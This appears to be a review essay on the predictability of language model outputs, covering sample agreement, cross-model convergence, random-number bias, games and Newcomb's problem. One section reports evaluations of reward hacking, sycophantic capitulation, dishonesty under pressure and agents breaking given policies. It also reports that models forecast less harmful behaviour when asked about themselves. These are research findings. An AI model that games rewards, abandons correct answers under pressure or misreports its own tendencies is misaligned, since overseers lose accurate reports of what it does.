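Researchers often use disagreement between samples to detect errors, on the theory that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the relevant knowledge. This method fails when all the samples agree. Liu measured error detection with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. On questions where all ten responses fell into one group, sampling-based methods scored 0.500, no better than chance. This result follows from the definition, since every such question gets an uncertainty of zero and every comparison is therefore a tie.

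Token entropy still varied on those questions and scored 0.603, only slightly better than chance. It scored 0.724 on GSM8K's school math problems, but response length alone scored 0.849 there, and adding entropy did not improve that score.

Agreement is more informative when it varies from question to question. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models as agents, which complete a task by taking a series of actions such as searches. Each agent made ten attempts at each of 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents. Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where an agent used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Answering only when three runs agreed gave an accuracy of 87% to 88% but left 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered.

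*Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) describes consistency as independent of correctness, because an agent can fail the same way every time. That is true by definition, but Mehta's results show that the two can be strongly correlated in practice. The correlation can weaken when developers make a model more consistent. Ok and colleagues removed about a third of the flips by combining a model's probabilities for one option order with those for the reverse order. Part of that reduction came from questions where the model now chose the same wrong option in every order.

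### Confidence about the world and about the next sample

A model's probabilities are calibrated about the world if the answers it gives an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Preference tuning can damage this calibration, as OpenAI found with GPT-4. The same probabilities still describe how often the model will give each answer, because the model samples its tokens from them.

A tuned model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated about the world and still predict the model's own answers very well. Suppose the model gives its usual answer a probability of 95% on a set of questions, and that answer is correct 60% of the time. Someone who predicts that the next sample will be the usual answer will be right 95% of the time, but they would be far too confident if they took 95% as the chance that the answer is true.

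An outsider who uses these probabilities must first adjust them for temperature and for any cutoff that excludes unlikely tokens.

Written reasoning causes a larger error. Suppose half of a model's reasoning texts lead to "yes" with 99% probability and the other half lead to "no" with 99% probability. Someone who reads the probabilities after one reasoning text will expect the same answer 99% of the time, but a fresh run has only a 50% chance of giving it. Predicting a fresh run requires averaging over many reasoning texts, usually by sampling them.

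Finally, the probabilities of the listed options may add up to much less than 1. Dierking and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two answer letters, which together made up 91% to 95% of the total before training. After SFT, only six of the twelve Llama models still gave the letters at least 80%. Comparing the letters shows which one a model is more likely to write, but not how likely it is to write either. The loss of steerability was just as severe in those six models, so it was not an artefact of the letters' low total probability.

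### Predicting a whole sequence of actions

A long sequence of actions can be hard to predict even when each step is easy to predict. If an outsider can predict each of 20 successive choices with 95% probability, given that the earlier ones went as expected, the chance of predicting all of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To have a 90% chance, they would need to be right about 99.5% of the time at each step. Using an earlier run as the prediction is even less accurate. If each step has only one alternative, chosen the other 5% of the time, two runs match at each step 90.5% of the time and match throughout only 14% of the time.

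This variation is considerable in agents. In Mehta's experiments, ten runs of the same agent on the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions. When ten runs produce four different sequences, the most common one occurs between three and seven times. The models ranked the same by consistency in a further 1,000 runs on 50 programming tasks. The study did not compare base models with tuned ones, so it does not show whether tuning reduces this variation.

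The calculation for 20 steps is too pessimistic if the uncertainty is concentrated in a few choices. If 19 steps were certain and one was 95% predictable, the outsider would predict the whole sequence correctly 95% of the time. For the Llama agent, runs diverged at the second step on about half of the questions. An outsider who sees that step may predict the rest much better than one who must forecast everything at the start. Different sequences can also lead to the same final answer.

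How much a difference matters depends on what the outsider needs to predict. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) proposes separate measures for the order of an agent's tool calls, their inputs, the point where two runs diverge and the final output. Two runs may both send an email but to different people, and someone who predicts only the type of action would miss that difference. Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Recursive Semantic Divergence* reports that using a measure of variation between runs as a reward made agents' behaviour considerably more consistent.

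### Hidden instructions and model updates

The prompt or model may change without an outsider knowing. Developers often put instructions in a system prompt that users can't see, and even one sentence can matter. In *MemToC*, researchers removed a sentence telling Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that it could not call the tool again. The model then followed correct tool outputs 9.3 percentage points less often, although the sentence gave no information about the tool's reliability. The model's tendency to keep its own answer hardly changed.

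Model updates can also make old records misleading. When Dierking and colleagues trained their one-sided models to recognise which action expressed each side, the models began following instructions again after a few training steps. Without an instruction, they still picked the trained side 90% of the time. Someone who checked only those default answers would see little change and wrongly predict that the updated model still ignored requests for the other side.

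## Predicting a model without sampling it

Someone who has never run a model can still guess that it will answer as other models or people do. Preference tuning makes such a guess more accurate only if it moves the model toward the guessed answer.

Suppose two base models each describe time as either a river or a thief, giving their more common answer 60% of the time, and tuning raises this to 94.5%. The table shows how often someone can correctly predict an answer from the second model by copying one answer from the first.

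| Favourites | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Both models favour the river | 52% | 90% |
| One favours the river, the other the thief | 48% | 10% |

Each model's own agreement rate rises from 0.52 to 0.90 in both rows, so this outsider's prediction depends on whether different models have the same favourite answer.

### Open-ended requests

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models, 25 of which appear in the main analysis. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1.0, with the least likely tokens excluded.

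The average embedding similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the combinations of model and request. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 for different pairs of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by different companies, used several of the same phrases to describe a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page about success.

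Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, far below 0.8. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to this comparison because any two sensible answers to one request share a subject and much of their vocabulary. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and found that pairs answering the same request with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeding 0.8.

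The lowest average similarities between models are therefore about the same as the similarity between two different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that some convergence remains, since pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as their different-idea pairs. But the figure they used from the original study came from pairs of answers by the same model, so it is not evidence that different models share ideas.

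Counting the ideas is more useful for prediction. For a request to write a metaphor about time, Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2% of the answers from the 43 models, all of which have public weights, and in 80.5% of the answers from 15 other models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who had sampled only the first group and guessed "river" for each answer from the second would have been right about four times in five. Among the second group's answers that offered just one metaphor, the river's share was higher, at 85.1%.

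Time is an unusually easy topic to predict. Its answers were among the least varied across twelve topics chosen in advance, which included love, silence and the internet. On average across the topics, the most common idea made up 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. The most effective rewordings of the request lowered this to about 35%, although they also increased the share of answers that the labelling model could not classify.

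A person might also guess the river without having seen any model's answers, because it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. How often people would write it themselves is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them, because they suspected language models had written most of the responses.

### Character names and lighthouses

Models can share a small pool of favourites and still differ in which one they use most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* reports on stories by 20 models, each of which had to include five given objects. When the instructions didn't mention names, a model's most common name went to about 21% of its named characters on average. One model rarely named its characters at all. The other 19, several of which are versions of the same model, had these favourites:

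| Most common name | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Leo or Léo | 7 |
| Elara | 4 |
| Tiber | 3 |
| Elias | 2 |
| Mara, Maya and Mira | 1 each |

Someone who always guessed Leo would correctly identify the most common character name for 7 of the 19 models, but even a model's most common name goes to only about a fifth of its characters. Across all models, the best single guess was Elara in English, which matched 18.0% of characters, and Leo in Spanish, which matched only 9.2%.

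The most common name also changed with the form of the request. Qwen 3.6 35B most often chose Elara when the five objects came as a written list, and Leo when they came as pictures. Knowing what parents name their children would hardly help predict a model's choice, because the five most common names in the models' stories included none of the top five from birth or population registers in English, Spanish or German, and only Leo in French.

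Settings can be easier to guess than names. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, using bare requests such as "Write a story." A lighthouse appeared in 51.2% of the stories, and 56% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5 had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". The paper's headline figure, that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 words, overstates how predictable they were because it counts a prediction as correct if any of eleven guesses appears.

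### Shared mistakes

Someone who knows the correct answer to a question can predict that the model will give that answer, and the prediction will be right as often as the model is. Other models' answers help with prediction mainly on the questions the model gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong.

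| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, as did models with the same architecture where that was known. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and architecture. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same option on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

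Random picking is a weak baseline here too, because some wrong options are usually more tempting than others, and two people who had never met might well choose the same one. The excess over 33% or 13% therefore reflects both how tempting an option is and anything the models have in common. Data on human test-takers' errors on the same questions would help separate the two.

Shared errors matter less for prediction as models become more accurate. Suppose two models answer the same 90% of questions correctly. If they give the same wrong answer to a third of the rest, they agree on 93.3% of all questions. If they give the same wrong answer to 60% of the rest, they agree on 96%. For two models that are right on the same half of the questions, overall agreement would be 66.7% and 80% in these two cases.

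Shared errors can be very common on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. A majority vote can therefore be a good forecast of another model's answer even if it is a poor way to find the right one.

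### Forecasting behaviour from other models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested how well various sources of information predict a model's behaviour. It used nine evaluations, covering topics including bias, dishonesty under pressure and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It tested 12 models from six companies, counting three of the models twice, once with written reasoning and once without.

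Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour under a range of conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the conditions are school and university subjects, and the rate is how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. A forecast predicts the rate for each condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. It scores well if it identifies the conditions in which the behaviour is more common, and scores zero if it gives every condition the same rate.

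The table shows average scores on conditions that the researchers had held back for the final test.

| Source of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |
| The model's forecast of its own behaviour, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its forecast for AI agents in general, from the same kind of description | 0.16 |
| Its forecast of its own behaviour, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
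| Its forecast for AI agents in general, after seeing them | 0.28 |
| Other models' forecasts of their own behaviour, after seeing them | 0.35 |

The best forecast was the average of the other models' measured rates, which required no samples from the target model. It did better than a separate model that scored 0.28 to 0.30 when given the target's results on other conditions.

The correlations for individual evaluations varied widely around the average. Other models' behaviour predicted reward hacking (0.89) and accuracy across subjects (0.83) well. It had almost no predictive value (−0.09) on one of the two tests of whether agents break the policies they have been given.

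Blandfort and Pawar use these correlations to estimate how much of a behaviour is specific to the model. Measured rates contain noise, so even a perfect forecast would reach only some maximum correlation c. If other models' behaviour achieves a correlation of r, the model-specific share is

1 − (r/c)².

For example, with r = 0.6 and c = 0.8, the share is 1 − 0.75², or about 0.44. The estimates ranged from about 0.04 for accuracy to about 0.97 for policy violations, with reward hacking at about 0.10. They depend on which other models are compared, so they are more useful for ranking the evaluations than as exact values.

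These results are about rates, and even a good forecast of rates may predict individual answers poorly. Measurements of other models may show that a model gives in more often on law than on chemistry, but not whether it will give in in a particular case. The correlation also ignores the overall level, so a forecast could rank every subject correctly while putting all the rates far too low. The method works only if someone has already measured other models under the same conditions.

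### Why self-descriptions come out generic

In this study, asking a model what it would do, instead of running it on the task, revealed little about that particular model. After seeing the test questions, models made forecasts that had an average correlation of 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with that of other models. Asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well as asking a model about itself.

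Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn a common picture of AI assistants from text about them, and that neither pretraining nor preference tuning rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. They also point out that a tendency across many situations is not represented in the computation behind any single response, so there may be nothing for the model to read off. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it, for example by changing what the training text said about AI assistants.

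Naming the model in the question changed its answers, mostly in its favour. Forecasts of harmful behaviour were 0.15 lower on a 0-to-1 scale when the question was about the model itself rather than AI agents in general. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in to a user's objections on any subject, so its forecast could not show which subjects it was more likely to give in on.

Frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', although the uncertainty was large enough to hide a modest improvement. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of each model's own behaviour. This improved some narrow forecasts, but it also changed the behaviour, so the self-reports partly described how the models had acted before fine-tuning.

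### Whether preference tuning causes the convergence

Models could resemble one another without any preference tuning. Companies pretrain them on much of the same web text. They also fine-tune them on responses from other models, as Olmo 3's developers did. Two models fine-tuned on the same model's responses may give the same answer even if neither was trained on any ratings.

To isolate the effect of preference tuning, researchers would need to measure how often different models agree before and after tuning. Most studies of similarity between models cover only finished models. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open and mention shared data and contamination by synthetic text as possibilities.

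*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) is a rare study of base models. Fortier, Chen and West had three base models complete the sentence "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", along with similar sentences about four other topics. The metaphors for time varied with this plain prompt. The test was then repeated with an assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help.", before the prompt. The table shows each model's most common metaphor when this opening was added, and that metaphor's share of 100 answers.

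| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

A few words in the prompt were thus enough to make base models repeat themselves, with no change to their weights, but the models didn't all repeat the same thing. Predicting Llama's most common metaphor for time every time would have matched at most 15% of OLMo's answers. For doubt and language, the three models had the same most common metaphor, though it usually made up less than half of the answers.

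By contrast, among the 43 finished models that Schaeffer and colleagues reanalysed, the river appeared in 90.2% of answers and the thief in 4.5%. Post-training may therefore have led different models to favour the same answer, which would help someone predict a model's answer without sampling it. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two studies used different prompts and models. Finding the same contrast between base and finished versions of the same models would be much stronger evidence.

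To study the role of SFT, Fortier and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama base model on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which involved the five topics or their usual comparisons. The tuned model had a clear favourite comparison for four of the five topics. Adding one training example that used a topic's existing favourite raised that comparison's share to between 48% and 92%. Adding one example with an implausible comparison, such as time as a sandwich, had no visible effect.

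They conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify convergence but cannot introduce it. But in their own results, an implausible metaphor for time did take hold once the training data contained five to seven copies of it. Developers train on far larger datasets in which one model's habits may recur thousands of times, so SFT could well introduce new favourites.

Fortier and colleagues found that in the finished OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines, each model's answers were very similar to one another right after SFT, and that DPO and RLVR made them only slightly more alike. This is evidence against preference tuning as the main source of repetition in those models. However, this part of the study didn't include the base models, so it doesn't show how much of the similarity came from SFT. It also didn't compare answers between models.

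Base models are also an imperfect baseline. Qwen3 needed the least prompting to converge, and the researchers suspect that its pretraining data contained many assistant-style responses. If recent base models were trained on other models' outputs, their shared tendencies may have come from earlier tuned models.

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's public training data. The name Elias appeared about 2,400 times per million words in the stories they generated, compared with 2.7 times in a collection of contemporary novels. Its rate in the pretraining data was similarly low. Even in the fiction used for post-training it was only 53 per million. They then counted the stories at each stage of post-training that contained at least one of the 11 words:

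| Stage | Stories | Share with at least one of the words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 68,674 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 10.9% |

The higher shares at the later stages fit the idea that preference tuning amplified a rare kind of story. But for preference pairs, Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred response. If lighthouses were as common in the rejected stories, training on the pairs would do little to make the model produce more of them. Comparing the preferred and rejected stories would be easy with public data. Retraining the model without the 3,000 or so stories that contain these words would be a stronger test.

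Preference tuning may plausibly help make different models agree, but no study has yet separated its effect from that of shared data. There is better evidence that base models already strongly favour certain answers, and SFT alone can bring out this tendency.

### People as forecasters

Someone who knows nothing about language models might predict a model's choices by imagining what a person would choose. This works better the more closely the model's choices match human ones, and tuning may change how closely they match.

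Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, tested how well models predict *people*. They compared 120 base models with tuned versions from the same developer on 10,050 decisions people had made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept a proposed split of money in a bargaining game. They gave each model the rules, the person's role and the dialogue so far, and read off the probabilities of "accept" and "reject". They then correlated these probabilities with the people's actual decisions.

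| Type of game | Base model predicted people better | Tuned model predicted people better |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |

The base model won 213 of the 235 valid comparisons. It also won about five times as often as the tuned model when both received the prompt in the same format, so the chat template doesn't explain the result. These counts don't show how large the differences were.

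The pattern reversed for simpler decisions. Tuned models won about four times as often in single-round games and about twice as often on choices between lotteries. They also did better in the first round of longer games, before the players had any history. Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning favours *normative* behaviour (how people ought to act) over the retaliation and shifting trust that develop in a long game.

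The study tested how well models predict people, but correlation is symmetric, so the results also apply to people predicting models. Human decisions predict a tuned model's probabilities less well than its base model's in long games, and better in simple ones. A person who reasons "I would refuse this offer out of spite" may therefore predict a tuned model less well in round eight than in round one. However, the prompts put the model in a human participant's position, and an assistant making decisions for a user might act differently.

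*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) also finds that the base model fitted human behaviour better than its post-trained version in nearly every comparison, and that the gap widened over successive generations of Qwen models. The paper points out that if tuned models fit less well only because they give their usual answer too consistently, whereas people vary, then the tuned model's most likely choice should still match people's choices at least as often as the base model's does.

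Neither study asked people to forecast a model's answers, so neither shows whether people wrongly expect models to behave like humans. People who have used chatbots may already expect them to be more polite and cautious than a person. To find out, researchers could ask participants to predict both a model's answer and another person's answer to the same question. If the two predictions were similar even on questions where models and people behave differently, participants would be expecting models to be more humanlike than they are. Repeating the test with base and tuned versions of one model would show whether tuning makes the forecasts more accurate. Participants would need to work without a chatbot, since some might otherwise ask the model.

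## Games and random choices

In some games, a player's score depends on whether another player anticipates their choice, and being easy to guess can help or hurt depending on the game. These games therefore test predictability more directly than diversity measures do.

### The price of being guessed

In rock-paper-scissors, rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper and paper beats rock. Suppose a win scores 1 point, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who makes each move a third of the time averages 0 points a round against any opponent. If the player instead chooses rock 60% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 10%, an opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of the rounds and loses 10%, for an average gain of 0.5 points a round.

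The player's expected loss depends on more than the top-answer share. If the same player chose scissors 30% of the time and paper 10%, the top-answer share would still be 0.60 and the agreement rate would be 0.46. But an opponent who always played paper would gain only 0.3 points a round on average, because they would lose to scissors more often.

An opponent who doesn't yet know a player's habits can't profit from them, even if the player always makes the same move.

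### Base and tuned models against an adversary

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the Llama-3.1 base model with three successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 and with Llama-Instruct, Meta's own tuned version, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors at temperature 1 against a program that could read its probabilities and always played the move that beats the model's most likely move. In a second game, hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places and the program searched the most likely one.

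In both games, the model lost whenever it made its most likely choice. Its loss rate therefore estimates its average top-answer share.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Base | 47.9% | 49.4% | 33.1% | 24.5% |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | 51.4% | 47.7% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
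| Tülu 3 after DPO | 58.1% | 55.2% | 75.0% | 65.1% |
| Tülu 3, finished | 61.4% | 55.9% | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Llama-Instruct | 57.8% | 67.1% | 56.5% | 69.0% |

In hide-and-seek, SFT raised the loss rate by 26 points in the smaller model and 22 in the larger one. DPO added 16 and 18 points, and the final reinforcement learning stage added no more than 3. The chat template may explain part of the change from base to SFT, but it does not explain the increase at DPO. This is good evidence that preference tuning itself made these models' choices easier to guess.

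The results for rock-paper-scissors are less clear. The 70B model made its most likely move slightly less often after SFT than before, yet it lost 21.3 points per 100 rounds, compared with 15.0 for the base model. When the base model departed from its usual move, it more often happened to play the one that beat the program. A different opponent could have exploited this by playing the base model's most likely move each time, which would have gained it about 18 points per 100 rounds, assuming the model's play stayed the same. The base model would still have lost the fewest points, but by a smaller margin.

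The tuned models were also more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. An opponent without access to the probabilities could use this difference to decide when to trust a guess.

West and Potts also held a small poetry contest, reasoning that original writing has to be hard to predict. Three 70B models (the base model, Llama-Instruct and the finished Tülu 3) wrote four-line poems on four everyday topics, and people made 720 comparisons between pairs of poems. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, and the tuned models wrote the most pleasant ones. Readers' overall preferences correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but barely with originality (−0.08). If the raters behind preference data have similar tastes, tuning will reward pleasant poems. However, the contest didn't measure whether a model's poems differed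 from one another, and a model could write the same original poem every time.

### Random numbers

When West and Potts asked models for a random whole number from 0 to 10, all the tuned models favoured 7, and Llama-Instruct gave it most of the time. The base models also gave 7 more than any other number, but their answers were much closer to uniform. Of the tuned models, the SFT checkpoint was closest to uniform.

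Asking for ten numbers in one response made the overall frequencies more even, but the tuned models usually avoided repeating a number. A random sequence of ten would contain about three repeats on average and would have no repeats only 0.15% of the time. Avoiding repeats makes the later numbers easier to guess. If a model never repeats a number, someone who has seen the first nine has only two candidates for the last and can guess it at least half the time. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players (2026)* also argues that a list written in one response cannot show whether a model can sample independently.

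Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided sampling error by computing the probability of each number directly. This meant adding the probabilities of the number's usual spellings, each multiplied by the probability that the model stops there, so that 17 doesn't also count as 1. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform. The table gives six of the pairs for numbers from 1 to 30. Distance is the share of probability that would have to move to make the distribution uniform, and its maximum here is 0.967.

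| Model | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Favourite, base | Favourite, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.178 | 0.964 | 30 | 15 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

Only three of the 15 pairs had the same favourite before and after tuning. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B gave 17 a probability of 18%, and the tuned version almost never chose it. These changes don't fit the simple sharpening that Zhang and colleagues derive from typicality bias, which would leave the order of equally good answers unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the base models saw two worked examples instead of a chat template, and many of them had only a slight favourite. Ansari also compared only base and finished models, so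 the change could come from SFT, preference tuning or another stage.

A person could predict some of these choices without sampling the models. Each tuned model answered with and without the opening "Answer: ", giving 33 usable combinations of model and prompt. For numbers from 1 to 10, 7 was the most common answer in 28 of them. For larger ranges, no number was the most common answer in more than 42% of the combinations. Tuned models also almost never chose the first or last number in a range or a multiple of ten, but for 1 to 100, ruling out those eleven numbers raises the chance that a random guess is correct only from 1% to 1.1%.

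*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe (2026)* reports similar favourites. A tuned model chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of cases. Five other model families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1 on the same task, although Ansari's tuned models nearly always avoided the endpoint 1.

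### Random choices in multimodal models

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, introduced RandomBench, a set of 100 text tasks and 100 image tasks, most of which ask for a random choice. They tested seven models that accept images, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model answered every task 50 times at temperature 1, without written reasoning.

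One of their measures is the top answer's share minus the share expected by chance. It estimates how much more often someone with access to the model could guess its answer than someone guessing at random. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average scores, 0.57 on text and 0.71 on images, and Grok 4 Fast had the lowest on text, 0.23. With 50 samples, a fair coin would score about 0.06 on average.

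The language of the request strongly affected the answers. GPT 5.1 called heads 84% of the time in English and 54% in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite split its answers evenly in Spanish but gave the same answer every time in Chinese. Someone who sampled a model in one language could therefore badly misjudge its answers in another.

Some of the image results are harder to interpret. In one task, the models had to choose among four roses that were identical except that the third was very slightly blurred. Claude chose the third rose in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese trials. This could be because of the blur or because of a habit of choosing the third position, and the only way to tell would be to move the blur. Another task showed a drawing of a cat labelled "DOG" and asked the models to name the animal. Six of the seven models always answered "dog" in both languages, but this question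 has a correct answer, so the result is weak evidence about random choice.

Zheng and colleagues also report that models with higher user ratings varied their answers less. They compared seven models from different companies and no base versions, so this doesn't show that tuning caused the difference.

### Giving a model a source of randomness

Models can often work out that they should randomise and still fail to do it. *Failure to Mix (2025)* had models play an uneven version of matching pennies, in which two players choose heads or tails at the same time and the best strategy mixes the two in fixed proportions. The models derived the right proportions but did not follow them.

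*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs (2026)* finds that sufficiently capable models can generate fairly random numbers by running code or by working through a random-number algorithm in their written reasoning. But both methods take a lot of computation when an agent needs many draws. Code can also fail if it fixes its seed, the starting value that determines the whole sequence. The program then returns the same numbers on every run, and anyone who knows the code and the seed can predict them.

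*String Seed of Thought (2025)* describes a prompt that, without any tool, has the model write a long, random-looking string and then use the whole string to choose its move. This can work even if each character is fairly predictable. Suppose the model converts 20 characters to numbers, adds them up and chooses heads if the total is even. If each number is independently odd 80% of the time, the total is even 50.002% of the time. An outsider therefore has almost no advantage over chance unless they can read the string and work out the choice. The method gives no protection if the model always writes the same string or makes systematic arithmetic errors.

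Even a perfect source of randomness helps only if the model uses it. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin? (2025)* separates the decision to randomise from the ability to do so. In its game, two players race horses of different speeds and can use each horse only once, so a predictable order is easy to beat. The researchers offer the model random options and observe whether it takes them.

### Meeting without communication

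Predictability helps when players want to make the same choice but can't communicate. People often solve this problem by choosing an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. Two copies of a model given the same prompt make the same choice at the model's agreement rate. Tuning that raised this rate from 0.30 to 0.58 would nearly double how often they coordinate, even if the shared choice didn't stand out.

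*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main results cover seven open models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families. Each model answered every question 90 times, 30 in each of three option orders. The main measure is the agreement rate between players, multiplied by the number of options.

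When simply asked to choose, the models matched one another more often than people did. When asked to coordinate, the models kept a smaller lead on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Agreeing by default is therefore not the same as being good at anticipating another player. When the models were asked for the option most culturally relevant to people, they did as well as people or better on both sets.

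More reasoning didn't improve coordination. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long arguments and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. Choosing the first option works only if all the players see the same order. If two copies each see ten options in their own random order and always choose the first, they pick the same option 10% of the time.

Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated substantially better because their answers varied less. This is the study's closest evidence on copies of a model, but related models are not copies. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of tuning, which would require comparing copies of a base model with copies of its tuned version on the same games.

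Tuning can also make different models less likely to choose the same number. In Ansari's calculations, the tuned Gemma 3 4B almost always chose 17 and the tuned Gemma 3 1B almost always chose 15. Their choices would match less than 1% of the time, compared with 3% for two models that chose uniformly from 1 to 30.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a chooser faces two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser can take both boxes or only the second. Beforehand, a predictor put the $1,000,000 in the second box only if it expected the chooser to take that box alone.

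Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever option the chooser takes, the expected payoffs are

one box: p × $1,000,000

both boxes: (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking one box pays more once p exceeds 0.5005, or 50.05%. At 90% accuracy, the payoffs are $900,000 and $101,000.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. Taking both yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty, however accurate the predictor is. Evidential theorists reply that people who take one box tend to leave with far more money.

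If the chooser is a language model, a predictor that can run it may easily pass the 50.05% mark. Suppose the model makes its usual choice with probability q, and nobody knows in advance which choice that is. A predictor that runs the model once on the same prompt and copies the result is right with probability q² + (1 − q)², the agreement rate. This exceeds 50.05% once q is above about 0.516, and at q = 0.99 the predictor is right 98% of the time.

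The evidential argument needs more than high accuracy, because the choice must also carry information about the box. Suppose the chooser already knows that the model takes one box 99% of the time. An independent run fills the box 99% of the time whichever option the model then takes, so even the evidential calculation favours taking both. Taking one box pays more only if the box is over 0.1 percentage points more likely to be full when the model takes one box than when it takes both.

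With greedy decoding, copies of a model given the same prompt should make the same choice, so a match doesn't depend on chance. Small differences in computation can still make their choices differ. When Ansari ran the same models on two machines that used different number formats, the greedy answers matched in 117 of 125 cases.

A predictor who lacks the exact prompt may do far worse. Asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned Qwen3-1.7B chose 12 with 81% probability. When its reply had to begin with "Answer: ", it chose 15 with 99% probability. Someone who ran the model without that opening would predict 12 and almost always be wrong. A hidden instruction that changes the model's choice of boxes could mislead a predictor in the same way.
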